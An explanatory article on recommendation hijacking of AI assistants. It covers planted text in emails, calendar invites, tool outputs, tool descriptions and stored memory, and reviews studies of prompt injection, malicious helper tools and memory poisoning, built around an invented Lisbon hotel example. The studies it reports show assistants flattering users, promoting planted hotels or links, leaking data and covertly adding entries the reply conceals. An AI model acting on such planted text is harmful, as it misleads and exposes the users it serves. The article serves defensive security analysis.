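# Recommendation hijacking across the connected tools of AI assistants

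## What the attack is and what it needs

Recommendation hijacking means making an AI assistant promote an option because an outsider wants it promoted, not because it suits the user. An assistant here is a language model that answers a user and can call connected tools, for example to search a mailbox, check a calendar or look through a hotel site before it replies. Strangers write much of what these tools return. Anyone with the user's address can send an email, and a hotel writes its own listing. If a stranger's text changes the assistant's advice, the stranger has influenced a decision that the user thinks of as their own.

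The text and the advice can concern different subjects. A domain here is an area of use with its own data and decisions, such as email, travel, health or investing, not an internet address. A cross-domain path is a route by which content from a source in one domain can affect a recommendation in another, as when an email changes the choice of a hotel. Researchers who build recommender systems, the software behind film and shopping suggestions, use the similar phrase "cross-domain recommendation" for a technique that involves no attacker. It uses data about a person's taste in one domain, such as films, to suggest items in another, such as books.

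### How several connectors feed one answer

A language model relies on the software around it to open a mailbox. The software does this through a connector, a link that lets an assistant read or act on one service. When the user asks a question, the software sends it to the model with a description of each available tool. The model replies with a request to call one of them. The software runs the call, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends all of it back to the model, which either requests another call or answers. The model's context is all the text it has been given when it produces an answer.

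*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a function from contexts to actions, a = T(c). The context c contains the dialogue, tool outputs, retrieved passages and stored memory. The action a is a reply in ordinary language and a list of tool calls, which may be empty. After each action, the software appends the tools' output to c and runs the function again. An email that the assistant opened at the second step is therefore still in c at the sixth, when the model writes its hotel advice.

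Many assistants now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes it as a way to connect assistants to the systems that hold data without building a custom link for each source. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

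The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three parts. The host is the application that the user sees. A server is a program that offers one service to the host, such as a calendar. Inside the host, a client maintains the connection to each server, with one client per server. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) separates the services by specifying that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the host keeps the full conversation and brings together text from all the servers. MCP's *Architecture overview* describes how the host merges the tools of all connected servers into a single list for the model and returns each result as part of the conversation.

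The protocol does not require the host to mix them. The standard does not cover how an application manages its context, so a developer could keep email text out of the context when the user asks about travel. In practice, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing implementations put full tool descriptions and tool outputs into the context.

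### A hotel in Lisbon

In this invented example, an assistant has six connectors: email, calendar, web search, notes, market data and hotel booking. Its user, who lives in London, asks for a hotel for a two-day meeting in Lisbon. The calendar has the meeting's dates and address. A note records that the user sleeps badly and wants a quiet room for at most £160 a night. The market data connector, which the user mostly consults about shares, also supplies the pound-euro exchange rate.

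This arrangement is ordinary. The travel planner in the Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* uses a travel server, a weather server and a server for calendar and email. The assistant reads the user's calendar and past trips before it books a hotel in Barcelona.

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to recommend the Hotel Corvane, also invented, which meets the price limit but overlooks a busy road. The Corvane is the target, meaning the product, source or action that the attacker wants recommended. A source is any place from which text or data enters the assistant's context. The six connectors differ a good deal in who can write to them.

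| Connector | What it contributes to the hotel request | Who else can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Meeting details, old booking confirmations | Anyone who has the address |
| Calendar | Dates and place of the meeting | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts |
| Web search | Pages about hotels and the city | Anyone who publishes a page |
| Notes | Quiet room, price limit | People who share a note; authors of text that the user pasted in |
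| Market data | Exchange rate | The data vendor and the firms whose news it carries |
| Hotel booking | Listings, prices, reviews | Hotels and their guests |

The planted content and the recommendation are both in the travel domain if the attacker uses the hotel's own listing, but they are in different domains if the attacker uses the mailbox.

### Where the idea came from, and its names

Work on hostile prompts before 2023 mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a model out of its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on innocent users, in which someone other than the user or the developer places hostile instructions in content that the assistant reads. They called this indirect prompt injection.

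Their mock assistant was much like the one in the hotel example. It could search the web, read the page the user had open, read and send email, and store notes in a small memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. The planted instructions steered the models, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the session. In one Bing Chat session, the researchers, playing the user, asked about tomorrow's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about the user's work and name, and later urged them to follow a link, using an invented story about an exclusive community. The model used flattery without being told to, since the planted text had instructed it only to persuade the user without raising suspicion.

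A question about the weather led the assistant to promote an unrelated website. This comes close to a cross-domain effect, except that the user had not asked for a recommendation. The demonstrations were qualitative, and the mock assistant ran on prepared content. They showed that such steering was possible with the models of 2023, but not how often it works. Greshake and colleagues anticipated the commercial use, listing undisclosed advertisements among the outputs an attacker might want, along with false summaries and hidden sources.

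The weakness they exploited remains. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces it to the way applications are built, with developers' instructions and third-party data sharing one natural-language context and no reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between them. The model would need dependable provenance, a record of which source each piece of text or data came from.

Indirect prompt injection and recommendation hijacking overlap, but either can occur without the other. An injected instruction may be used for theft without changing any recommendation, and a false price or forged review can change a recommendation even though it contains no instruction.

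The attack on recommendations has no settled name. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "provider-side indirect prompt injection", where the provider is the party whose product stands to gain. Microsoft (2026) coined "AI Recommendation Poisoning" for promotional instructions that companies try to slip into an assistant's memory, the information it stores and reuses in later conversations. Microsoft's term doesn't cover attacks that leave nothing in memory, such as a planted email that sways a single answer.

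Microsoft likens the practice to search-engine poisoning and adware, which raises the fair objection that hotels have always praised themselves and an assistant that reads listings will read some advertising. Wang and colleagues offer a usable answer, arguing that permission to publish content about a product does not carry authority to direct the user's assistant. The assistant can weigh a listing's claim that the Corvane is charming, but an instruction to keep the Corvane ahead of its rivals is an attempt to make that judgment for it. A lot of real marketing copy will be hard to classify as either a claim or an instruction.

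### Four conditions

For planted content to end in a bad hotel booking, four things have to hold:

- An outsider can write to a source.
- The assistant reads what the outsider wrote.
- The content persists until the decision.
- The user trusts the answer.

Write access is usually easy to get. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who does not control the user's request, the assistant's software or the model, but who can send an email, publish a web page, edit a shared document or calendar entry, insert a database record or tamper with a stored note. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds a less obvious place, the description that comes with each tool. The model relies on that description to decide when to call the tool, and the protocol does not validate its contents. Whoever supplies a connector can therefore also write to the context, before the user has asked anything.

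Getting the assistant to read the text is harder, especially across domains. An email has no effect if the assistant never opens it. Under MCP, the model decides when to call a tool, while the application chooses which read-only data, such as calendar entries or documents, to load with the question. A request for a hotel in Lisbon gives the assistant good reason to check the calendar and the booking site. It gives some reason to search the mailbox for the meeting's address or an old confirmation, and almost none to read company news in the market feed. A cross-domain attack therefore needs a user request that brings the source from the other domain into the conversation.

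Felendler and colleagues studied a variant of MCP that reduces this exposure. The model writes a program that calls the tools in a separate environment, and only the final result enters the context, so text that the program discards never reaches the model. But tool outputs can now flow into running code, and Felendler and colleagues count sixteen classes of attack that the design introduces or makes worse.

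The host keeps the conversation history, so a paragraph from an email remains available to the model when it turns to hotels. This did not change when MCP became a stateless protocol in July 2026, because the change concerns the traffic between host and server. Each request to a server now carries everything the server needs to process it, and the server infers nothing from earlier requests. A host that trims long conversations may drop the paragraph, or may carry its gist over in a summary. If the user asks about the hotel next week, in a new conversation, the content has to survive by another route, normally the assistant's memory or a source that the assistant reads again.

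Of the four, the user's trust has the least support in these sources. Greshake and colleagues expected that a confident tone and visible citations would lead people to over-rely on an assistant's answers, and Microsoft observes that users do not always verify AI recommendations as they might a stranger's advice. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement. The attack requires only modest trust, however, because the user only has to refrain from redoing the hotel comparison by hand, and they asked the assistant in order to avoid that work.

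Even with all four in place the attack can fail, because a model may read the planted text and give it no weight.

### Advice and action

Much of the security work on assistants concerns unauthorised actions. For example, a planted instruction might make the assistant forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The assistant has to call the tool that sends mail, and the host can stop that call. MCP's documentation suggests approval dialogs for individual tool calls and logs of what the tools did. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this human approval at the host as the primary and often the only line of defence against the risks of assistants that act.

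A steered recommendation gives the host no comparable action to stop. The assistant reads the calendar and searches the booking site, both legitimate steps, and then writes a paragraph recommending the Hotel Corvane. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, that last step is a reply with an empty list of tool calls, and it changes nothing outside the conversation. Their test counts an attack as successful only when the assistant takes an unauthorised high-impact action, such as leaking private data, sending a message without authority or making a destructive change. The Corvane paragraph would not count, so the test does not measure whether a defence protects the assistant's advice, even when the defence scores perfectly.

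The user then carries out the harmful step by booking and paying for the room. If they ask the assistant to book it, the approval dialog may well appear and work as designed, but they will approve the attacker's choice because by then they want the Corvane.

The harm is also hard to see from a single answer. In the example, the Corvane exists, its price is real, and it meets the user's budget, but without the planted text the assistant would have named a quieter place. Researchers therefore rely on paired runs of the same task, one with clean content and one with manipulated content, and measure the attack's effect by the difference between them.

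Wang and colleagues did this for 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models, including GPT-5, playing the user. The attacker could write only content attached to its own product. It gained no permissions, changed no facts about the candidates and never saw the user's private data. The product was always compatible with the user's core requirements. The researchers counted a success only when the simulated user explicitly chose the attacker's product. Compared with neutral content, the full attack raised the success rate in all 18 pairings of test environment and simulated user. The average gains in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points.

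Those effects are large for an attack that breaks no access rule, but they were measured on simulated users, and how real people would respond remains unknown. The planted content and the recommendation were also in the same domain, since each provider wrote about the product it wanted chosen. The user's private details crossed into that domain when the assistant took requirements and preferences from the user's stored context and turned them into reasons for choosing the target. In the hotel example, the assistant would quote the user's note about sleeping badly as a reason to book the Corvane's one room at the rear.

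## How planted text crosses from one source to another in a single conversation

Promoting the Hotel Corvane through the user's mailbox takes an attacker more steps than editing the hotel's own listing, and the attack can fail at any of them.

### From the mailbox to the hotel list

The attacker sends an email that looks like a practical note for people attending the Lisbon meeting. One paragraph addresses any assistant that reads it and directs the assistant towards the Corvane. The attacker doesn't need to know that the user sleeps badly or has a limit of £160, because the assistant can add personal reasons itself, as happened in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The attacker can therefore send the same email to everyone at the meeting.

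If the attacker sends the planted text by email, a spam filter may stop it. If the attacker sends a calendar invitation instead, the user's settings affect whether it reaches the calendar. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) explains that Google Calendar often adds invitations to the schedule as soon as they arrive, but users can make it wait until they have responded by email.

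Next, the user asks for a hotel. The calendar shows when the meeting is but not when the flights land and leave, so the assistant searches the mailbox for "Lisbon". The search returns the airline's confirmation and the attacker's email. If the flights had been in the calendar, the assistant might never have opened the mailbox. The user could also have disconnected the mailbox, or the developer could have limited such searches to known senders.

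Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured how the order of tool calls affects whether the agent follows planted instructions. Rashidi wrote 20 office scenarios, each solvable with three tool calls, and planted instructions in the output of one call. GPT-4o-mini carried them out in 60% of runs when they came with the first output, 20% with the second and 10% with the third.

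The attack's success rate is the chance that the assistant reads the planted text multiplied by the chance that it then follows the text. Moving the text from the first tool call's output to the second's mainly lowered the chance that the model read it. When the text was in the first output, the model reached it in 18 of 20 runs and followed it in 12. When the text was in the second, the model reached it in only 7 runs and followed it in 4. In the other 13, it finished before making the second call. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the instructions, wherever they were placed, partly because it made fewer tool calls. The samples are small and Rashidi counted actions such as forwarding a file, so the percentages don't carry over to hotel advice, but they do suggest that the attacker benefits if the assistant searches the mailbox early.

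Once the search has run, the host adds the email to the context. A developer can put a filter at this point, but it has to examine tool results as well as user messages. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a consumer assistant rejected a merchant's sentence in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence when the assistant fetched it from an ordinary web page. On the assistant's premium tier, the strongest wording changed the recommendation in 11 of 13 trials, while a control page without the sentence changed it in none of 12. The planted sentences stated facts and gave no orders, and both the sentences and the recommendations concerned shopping. The test did not include a mailbox, but email also enters the context as retrieved content.

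A second barrier is to have a separate model read the mailbox and pass on only the travel dates. This keeps out a planted paragraph about a hotel, which a free-text summary could include. Without such a barrier, the paragraph stays in the context and may still influence the assistant's replies after the user objects. In a multi-turn version of their test, Wang and colleagues found that a provider's goal could keep shaping the assistant's replies after the simulated user had resisted it.

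The model now has the list of hotels, the user's note and the attacker's paragraph in its context. Zhang and colleagues show what can happen next with a case from AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for prompt injection. A user planning five days in Paris and London asks for the highest-rated hotel in each city within a budget. Text planted in the hotel reviews is meant to make the final answer praise one particular hotel. The model, Qwen3-Max, makes the tool calls the task requires, and the attack takes effect only in the final reply. The assistant cannot discard the reviews, because the same records hold the ratings it needs. The planted text and the advice both concern travel.

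*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compares an example of this kind of attack, which it calls overt, with a covert one. In the covert example, the assistant adds a calendar entry for the promoted hotel, then gives the user a normal comparison that recommends other hotels. The unwanted entry appears in the log of tool calls but not in the reply. In the overt attack, the user can read the promotion, but nothing in the reply shows that someone else planted it.

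The last barrier is the model itself, which may ignore the planted paragraph. The developer can also run the request a second time without the outside data and compare the answers. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) proposes this check for Google's assistant. It works better for actions than for advice. An email about hotels should not cause the assistant to open a window, so a difference there is suspicious. But a genuine email that moves the meeting across town should change the choice of hotel, and the check would flag that too.

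### Three carriers

Besides sending an email, an attacker can get text into the context by controlling a tool's output or the description the model reads to learn what a tool is for.

| Carrier | What the attacker has to control | When it enters the context | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content in a legitimate source | One email, review, listing or page | When the assistant retrieves that item | A paragraph about the Corvane in an email |
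| Output of a malicious or compromised tool | The tool's code or the server behind it | When the assistant calls the tool | A price converter that returns altered prices |
| A tool's own description | The text registered with the tool | Before the assistant calls any tool | A weather tool whose description also promotes the Corvane |

Attackers need the least access when they plant text in legitimate sources. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, study this attack on web agents, assistants that operate a browser, and call it Cross-Site Prompting. The name follows cross-site scripting, an old attack in which hostile code placed on a trustworthy website runs in a visitor's browser. Here, the attacker leaves ordinary language in a review, a post, a seller's listing or an advertisement, and the visitor's web agent treats it as an instruction. In their leading example, a review on a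 shop's product page makes the agent post the user's credit card details as a reply. The planted text and the harmful action are on the same site, so "cross-site" does not mean "cross-domain".

Villa and colleagues' defence removes page content that the task doesn't need and disables buttons that lie outside it. It cut the average success rate of their main attacks on simulated websites from 85.5% to 0.7%. They leave out fake reviews that influence which product the agent picks when the task requires reading reviews. They regard those as a matter for the platform's moderators and the model's reasoning. The 0.7% therefore doesn't cover fake reviews that steer the agent's choice of hotel, even if the agent never leaves the booking site.

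A tool's output enters the context just as an email does, but whoever runs the tool can change it from one request to the next. Shen and colleagues describe an attack in which a server the user has connected returns instructions along with its normal answer, and these instructions remain in the context while the model uses a trusted server. The malicious server never contacts the trusted one, but it can still cause the model to add a hidden recipient to an email or gradually move the conversation towards a different goal.

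A tool's description takes effect earliest. The host gives the model the descriptions of all connected tools in one list, so one tool can influence how the model uses another without ever running. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes a "shadowing attack" of this kind, in which one tool's description changes the web address or the inputs that the model uses with another. In the hotel example, the user could connect a weather service, never ask about the weather, and still receive advice shaped by the weather service's supplier.

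*MCPTox* (2025) reports that attack texts written for retrieved content succeed much less often when researchers move them into a tool's description. The model reads the description while planning, to learn what the tool can do, so an attacker has to write differently for it. A low success rate with reused text may only mean that the text was written for a different place, not that tool descriptions are hard to attack.

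### How a tool inserts itself beside another

The most detailed study of attacks between tools is *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The attacker supplies a tool, which a developer makes available to an assistant. The paper models the choice of tools as select(S, D), where S is the current context and D is the set of all tool descriptions. Anyone who writes one description therefore has some influence over every choice.

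The attacker describes the tool as a helper that prepares input for a popular tool, so that the assistant runs it first. LangChain, a software framework for building assistants, has a tool that fetches company news but needs a stock ticker, the short code under which a share trades. Li and colleagues added a tool that converts company names into tickers, and the assistant began to call it first, even though GPT-4o-mini could already supply the tickers itself. The popular tool works on whatever the helper returns, so a wrong input produces a wrong result. In one test run, a request about Netflix became a request about Nike.

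The helper is described as checking or completing the popular tool's output, so that the assistant will run it afterwards. It receives the genuine result and returns an altered version, which the assistant passes on to the user. One demonstration tool, presented as a validator of financial data, attacked through false figures alone by adding 10% to a stock price. Another was presented as adding tax and tips to taxi fares. On the Lisbon trip, a tool presented as adding city tax to hotel prices could push each of the Corvane's rivals above the user's £160 limit, which would remove them from the list.

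Most of these helpers work in the same domain as the tool they attach to, which makes them look useful. Format checkers are an exception. Li and colleagues built a tool that claims to check web addresses, and the assistant called it before any tool that takes a web address as input. An assistant can call such a checker before using the booking connector and again before using the notes connector, so a single malicious tool can reach several domains.

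To find out how many existing tools are exposed, they built a scanner called Chord. For each target tool, it works in three stages:

- It writes two malicious helpers, one to run before the target and one after, and gives each five test requests. If a helper gets itself called in fewer than three of the five, Chord rewrites its description in wording that language models tend to favour and tries again.
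- It tests whether the helper can extract data connected with the target.
- It tests whether the helper can alter the target's input or results.

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from LangChain and a similar framework, Llama-Index. They could run 66, mainly those that needed no paid account or complicated set-up. Chord inserted a helper beside 50 of the 66 (75%), extracted data from 48 (72%) and altered data for 45 (68%). The paper's introduction presents the last two percentages as shares of the tools Chord had hijacked, but in the results table they are shares of all 66. As shares of the 50 hijacked tools, they would be 96% and 90%.

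A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, so these figures are not the odds of success in a single conversation. Of the tools whose data Chord altered, half had it altered in at least two of the five rounds. Adding defences from earlier research made little consistent difference in a check on ten tools. When a helper ran after its target, it altered data in 41% of attempts without a defence and in 29% to 47% with one. Li and colleagues say this is because those defences search for output that is out of place, and a tax calculation fits beside a taxi fare.

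The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-4o called helpers before the target in 75% of tests, GPT-OSS 120B in 58% and Llama-4-Scout in 26%. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at identifying how a helper relates to its target, and they observed Llama-4-Scout making invalid calls and calling tools in the wrong order. But they used GPT-4o to create the helpers, which may have made the attack more effective against that model.

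For the hotel example, the paper shows that one tool can corrupt what another contributes. It does not measure how often the final recommendation changes, and Li and colleagues exclude attacks aimed directly at the model's decisions. Their attacker also needs someone to install the tool, not just an email address. They argue this is realistic because frameworks let developers import tools in bundles, volunteers write many of the tools, and some repositories do not check uploads. This makes a malicious tool possible, but the paper does not count how many are already in use.

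### Calendar invitations and Google's assistant

Nassi and colleagues did not need a tool of their own to attack the Gemini assistants that Google offered to the public in early 2025 (on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant). They sent invitations, emails and shared documents to their own accounts, and put most of the planted text in the title of a calendar event.

Google had already split the assistant into parts, with a central model that planned the work and called specialised agents for the calendar, the mailbox or the home. Each agent kept its context private, returned only its output and could not launch another agent. But a calendar agent's output includes event titles, so the planted title reached the central model when the user asked about the week's meetings. In many of the demonstrations, the instructions took effect one turn later, when the user said thank you. By then the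 central model was responding to a new message and could call a different agent. Instructions planted in a calendar invitation thus made the assistant open the windows of a flat, switch on a boiler and start a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

The demonstration closest to the hotel example in this literature used text planted in a calendar. A user asked about upcoming events, then thanked the assistant, which replied by recommending an investment in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with a link. This was a single recorded demonstration, with no success rate. The user had not asked for investment advice, and an unprompted tip after a question about meetings is easier to notice than one more hotel in a list of hotels.

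The researchers rated each threat by combining its likelihood with its impact, which was the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects.

| Risk rating | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive content; switching on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user |
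| Medium | Spam, including the investment tip; deleting events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the fourteen threats are rated high or above, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%. Disinformation, the only threat rated low, was also the only one in the first four rows of the analysis that the researchers did not demonstrate themselves. They relied on earlier work in which false information entered the assistant's long-term memory. The low rating is doubtful because the paper's text describes the impact of disinformation on safety as minor, while its table lists it as negligible. A minor impact would make the risk medium on the researchers' scale, the same as for spam.

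The spam rating also deserves a second look because it covers steered recommendations. Nassi and colleagues scored spam's financial impact as negligible, although the assistant was urging the user to invest. On their scale, a loss between $1,000 and $10,000 is severe. If a user put $2,000 into the project, the risk would be high even at the reduced likelihood they gave phishing, which also needs the user's cooperation. Their method gives the highest ratings to what the assistant does by itself and barely accounts for what a user does on its advice.

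Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google says it extended its requests for confirmation before sensitive operations, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It also reports rerunning the original attacks with many variations. A spoken investment tip involves no sensitive operation, so the confirmation requests do not cover it. Link detection might also have allowed the Kickstarter link, which led to a real page on a well-known site. The classifier is therefore the change most relevant to recommendations. The researchers separately estimated that a set of five safeguards would reduce spam and disinformation to a very low risk, but they based this on rescoring the attacks on paper, without repeating them.

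SafeBreach, the security company where one of the three researchers works, has since found that message notifications could also carry instructions to Gemini, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026) explains that in one version, the sender hides a question in a link, which the assistant doesn't read aloud. The user hears something harmless and says yes, and Gemini takes the answer as consent to a sensitive action. SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and Google reduced the problem in mid-November by improving its classifiers. Any request for confirmation protects users only if they know what they are being asked.

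In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had found another attack through calendar invitations. Text in an event's description led Gemini to expose details of private meetings and create deceptive events. According to Android Authority, the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach research, and Google has since added protections against it. Captain writes that hidden text in an invitation could also lead Gemini to recommend a scam website, but the findings The Hacker News describes concern stolen data and false events.

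Google fixed each of these attacks after researchers reported it, so none of them shows how the assistant would respond today. But the assistant can now combine more sources in one answer. Captain describes a feature called Personal Intelligence that lets Gemini, with the user's permission, draw on Gmail, Photos, search history and YouTube activity together.

### The experiment that is missing

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted content in one domain and measured how often recommendations changed in another across real connectors. The Kickstarter demonstration used a real product and crossed from the calendar to investing, but it had no repeated trials and no clean runs for comparison. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* included repeated trials and clean runs, but its planted sentences were on a shopping page and affected a shopping choice. Wang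 and colleagues measured what simulated users chose, but their test also stayed within one domain because each provider wrote about its own product.

Researchers could test this directly by making the same request for a Lisbon hotel many times, with the planted email present in half of the runs and a harmless email of similar length in the other half. They would need to record how often the assistant opened the email and how often it recommended the Corvane. If it rarely recommended the Corvane, the model might have resisted the text, or it might have found the flights in the calendar and never looked at the mailbox. An attacker can do little about a model that resists, but can get around an unread mailbox by sending the same text as a calendar invitation.

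## How stored memory carries the influence into later conversations

Once the assistant has saved the gist of a planted paragraph to its memory, the attacker can influence a later hotel recommendation even if the assistant doesn't open the mailbox again.

### From a page to a stored preference

The software keeps memory entries as text outside the model. Microsoft lists three kinds: personal preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions, such as a request to cite sources.

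Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the cycle with two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first conversation, the writing mechanism W reads the user's input U, including any attached document, and adds entries to the memory M. In a later conversation, the retrieval mechanism R selects entries relevant to the new input U′, and the model G writes the answer y with those entries in its context. Only W reads the document, so the document can affect the later answer only through the entries W wrote from it.

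The user can ask the assistant to remember something, or the model can choose to save a detail by calling a memory tool. In some systems, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the system has already taken in the hostile text by the time the manager runs.

Assistants differ in how they retrieve stored memories. ChatGPT reportedly puts every entry into the context. Mem0, a widely used memory framework, picks the entries closest in meaning to the new question, and other systems have a second model choose. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that ranking by similarity doesn't check whether an entry can be trusted, so a planted entry can rank as high as a real one.

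Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise a web page about back pain. Text planted in the page leads the assistant to record in memory that the user likes to stay at the Hotel Corvane in Lisbon. Six weeks later the user asks for a Lisbon hotel, and the assistant recommends the Corvane as a place the user already likes. Although the planted text came from a health page, the assistant saved it as an entry about travel, so ordinary retrieval finds it when the user asks for a hotel.

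The memory entry looks like the user's own preference because the assistant has rewritten the text as a sentence about the user and left out the page it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering: the assistant's summary removes the untrusted origin, so a defence that later inspects the entry does not flag it. The original text need not be false. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a social media post truthfully reports what someone else likes, and the assistant stores that as its own user's preference.

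### How often a planted entry changes a later answer

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. They hid planted text in news articles, legal filings, patents and other documents, and looked for a single wording that could carry any false memory in any document. The document's subject therefore need not match the memory's. The table gives their results for 500 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory meant to change what the assistant says in conversation, such as its stated preferences or beliefs. The last two columns come from a smaller set of later conversations and count only cases in which the false memory was in the context.

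| Model | Saved, when the model writes its own memory | Saved, with a separate manager | Affected the answer to a related question | Affected the answer to an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 83% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 78% | 5% |
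| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 85% | 6% |

Memories meant for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest false memories but then relied on them more than either GPT model did, so a model that rarely saves false memories can still rely heavily on the ones it has.

The attack's success depended most on whether the later question was related to the false memory. When a second model chose which memories to load, it picked the false one for 90% to 95% of related questions and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. With all the stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations on a related subject and at most 1.0% of those on an unrelated one. An attacker who wants to sell a hotel would therefore do best to plant a memory about hotels, though the page that carries it can be about anything.

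The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These trials used attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so they confirm that the weakness exists in real products but don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

Email can carry the same attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, used a working mail server to send personal assistants single hostile emails mixed in with harmless ones. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant saved the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply, and acted on it in a separate session, where requests concerned matters such as health, money and computer security. With GPT-5.4 running OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, 75.0% of attacks succeeded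 when the user had asked about the inbox and 87.5% when the assistant checked it on a schedule. These rates apply to memories already known to work on OpenClaw, because the researchers had first inserted 200 candidates directly into it and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Businesses already try this. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. The summary of their findings lists over 50 unique prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, while the section on scope lists 50 distinct examples. Some later reports confuse the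 number of prompts with the number of companies. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the figure as "over 50 companies".

Every case involved a legitimate business, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET. Their promoters advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. Most of the published examples carry influence only into later conversations on the same subject, as when a finance blog asks to be the assistant's preferred source on finance. Microsoft sees a risk of further spread, however, because an assistant that trusts a site may also trust strangers' comments on it.

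Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how often a recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who picks the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical. The sample includes only links that passed through email, so it can't show what share of websites use such buttons.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested how a saved entry can affect an assistant's choice of sources. He gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same questions about the US midterm elections and the same ten search results, with and without one stored sentence. A sentence stating that the user likes to read a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable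 effect. Hagar wrote the memories himself, and both the memory and the answer concerned news, so the experiment doesn't test whether a company can plant a memory or whether a memory about one subject affects answers about another. His sentence also states a reading preference, whereas the companies ask assistants to trust them. Still, this paired comparison shows that a single short entry can be enough to change the order in which recent models cite sources.

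Microsoft says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in its assistant, Copilot. Its listed defences are filters for known attack patterns, separation of the user's instructions from external content, controls that let users see and delete memories, and continuous monitoring. It gives no before-and-after rates. Separating the user's instructions from external content may help less here than with a planted email, because the button puts the company's text into the box where the user types.

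*AI Recommendation Poisoning*, by the security vendor Reflectiz, has since described "Ask AI" buttons with hidden prompts on marketing pages and on pages that compare a company with its competitors. It is an independent sighting, but it does not measure how the buttons affect recommendations.

The technique is listed in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE. Microsoft labels entry AML.T0080 "Memory Poisoning", but in ATLAS that number refers to a broader category, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers text that affects only the current conversation. The narrower entry, *Memory* (AML.T0080.000), covers planted memories that promote an attacker's hidden agenda as well as those that leak private conversations.

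### When a habit affects unrelated work

A memory can also influence unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that apply a user's personal habits to professional tasks. In one case, the user likes to skim novels, so the assistant runs a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue.

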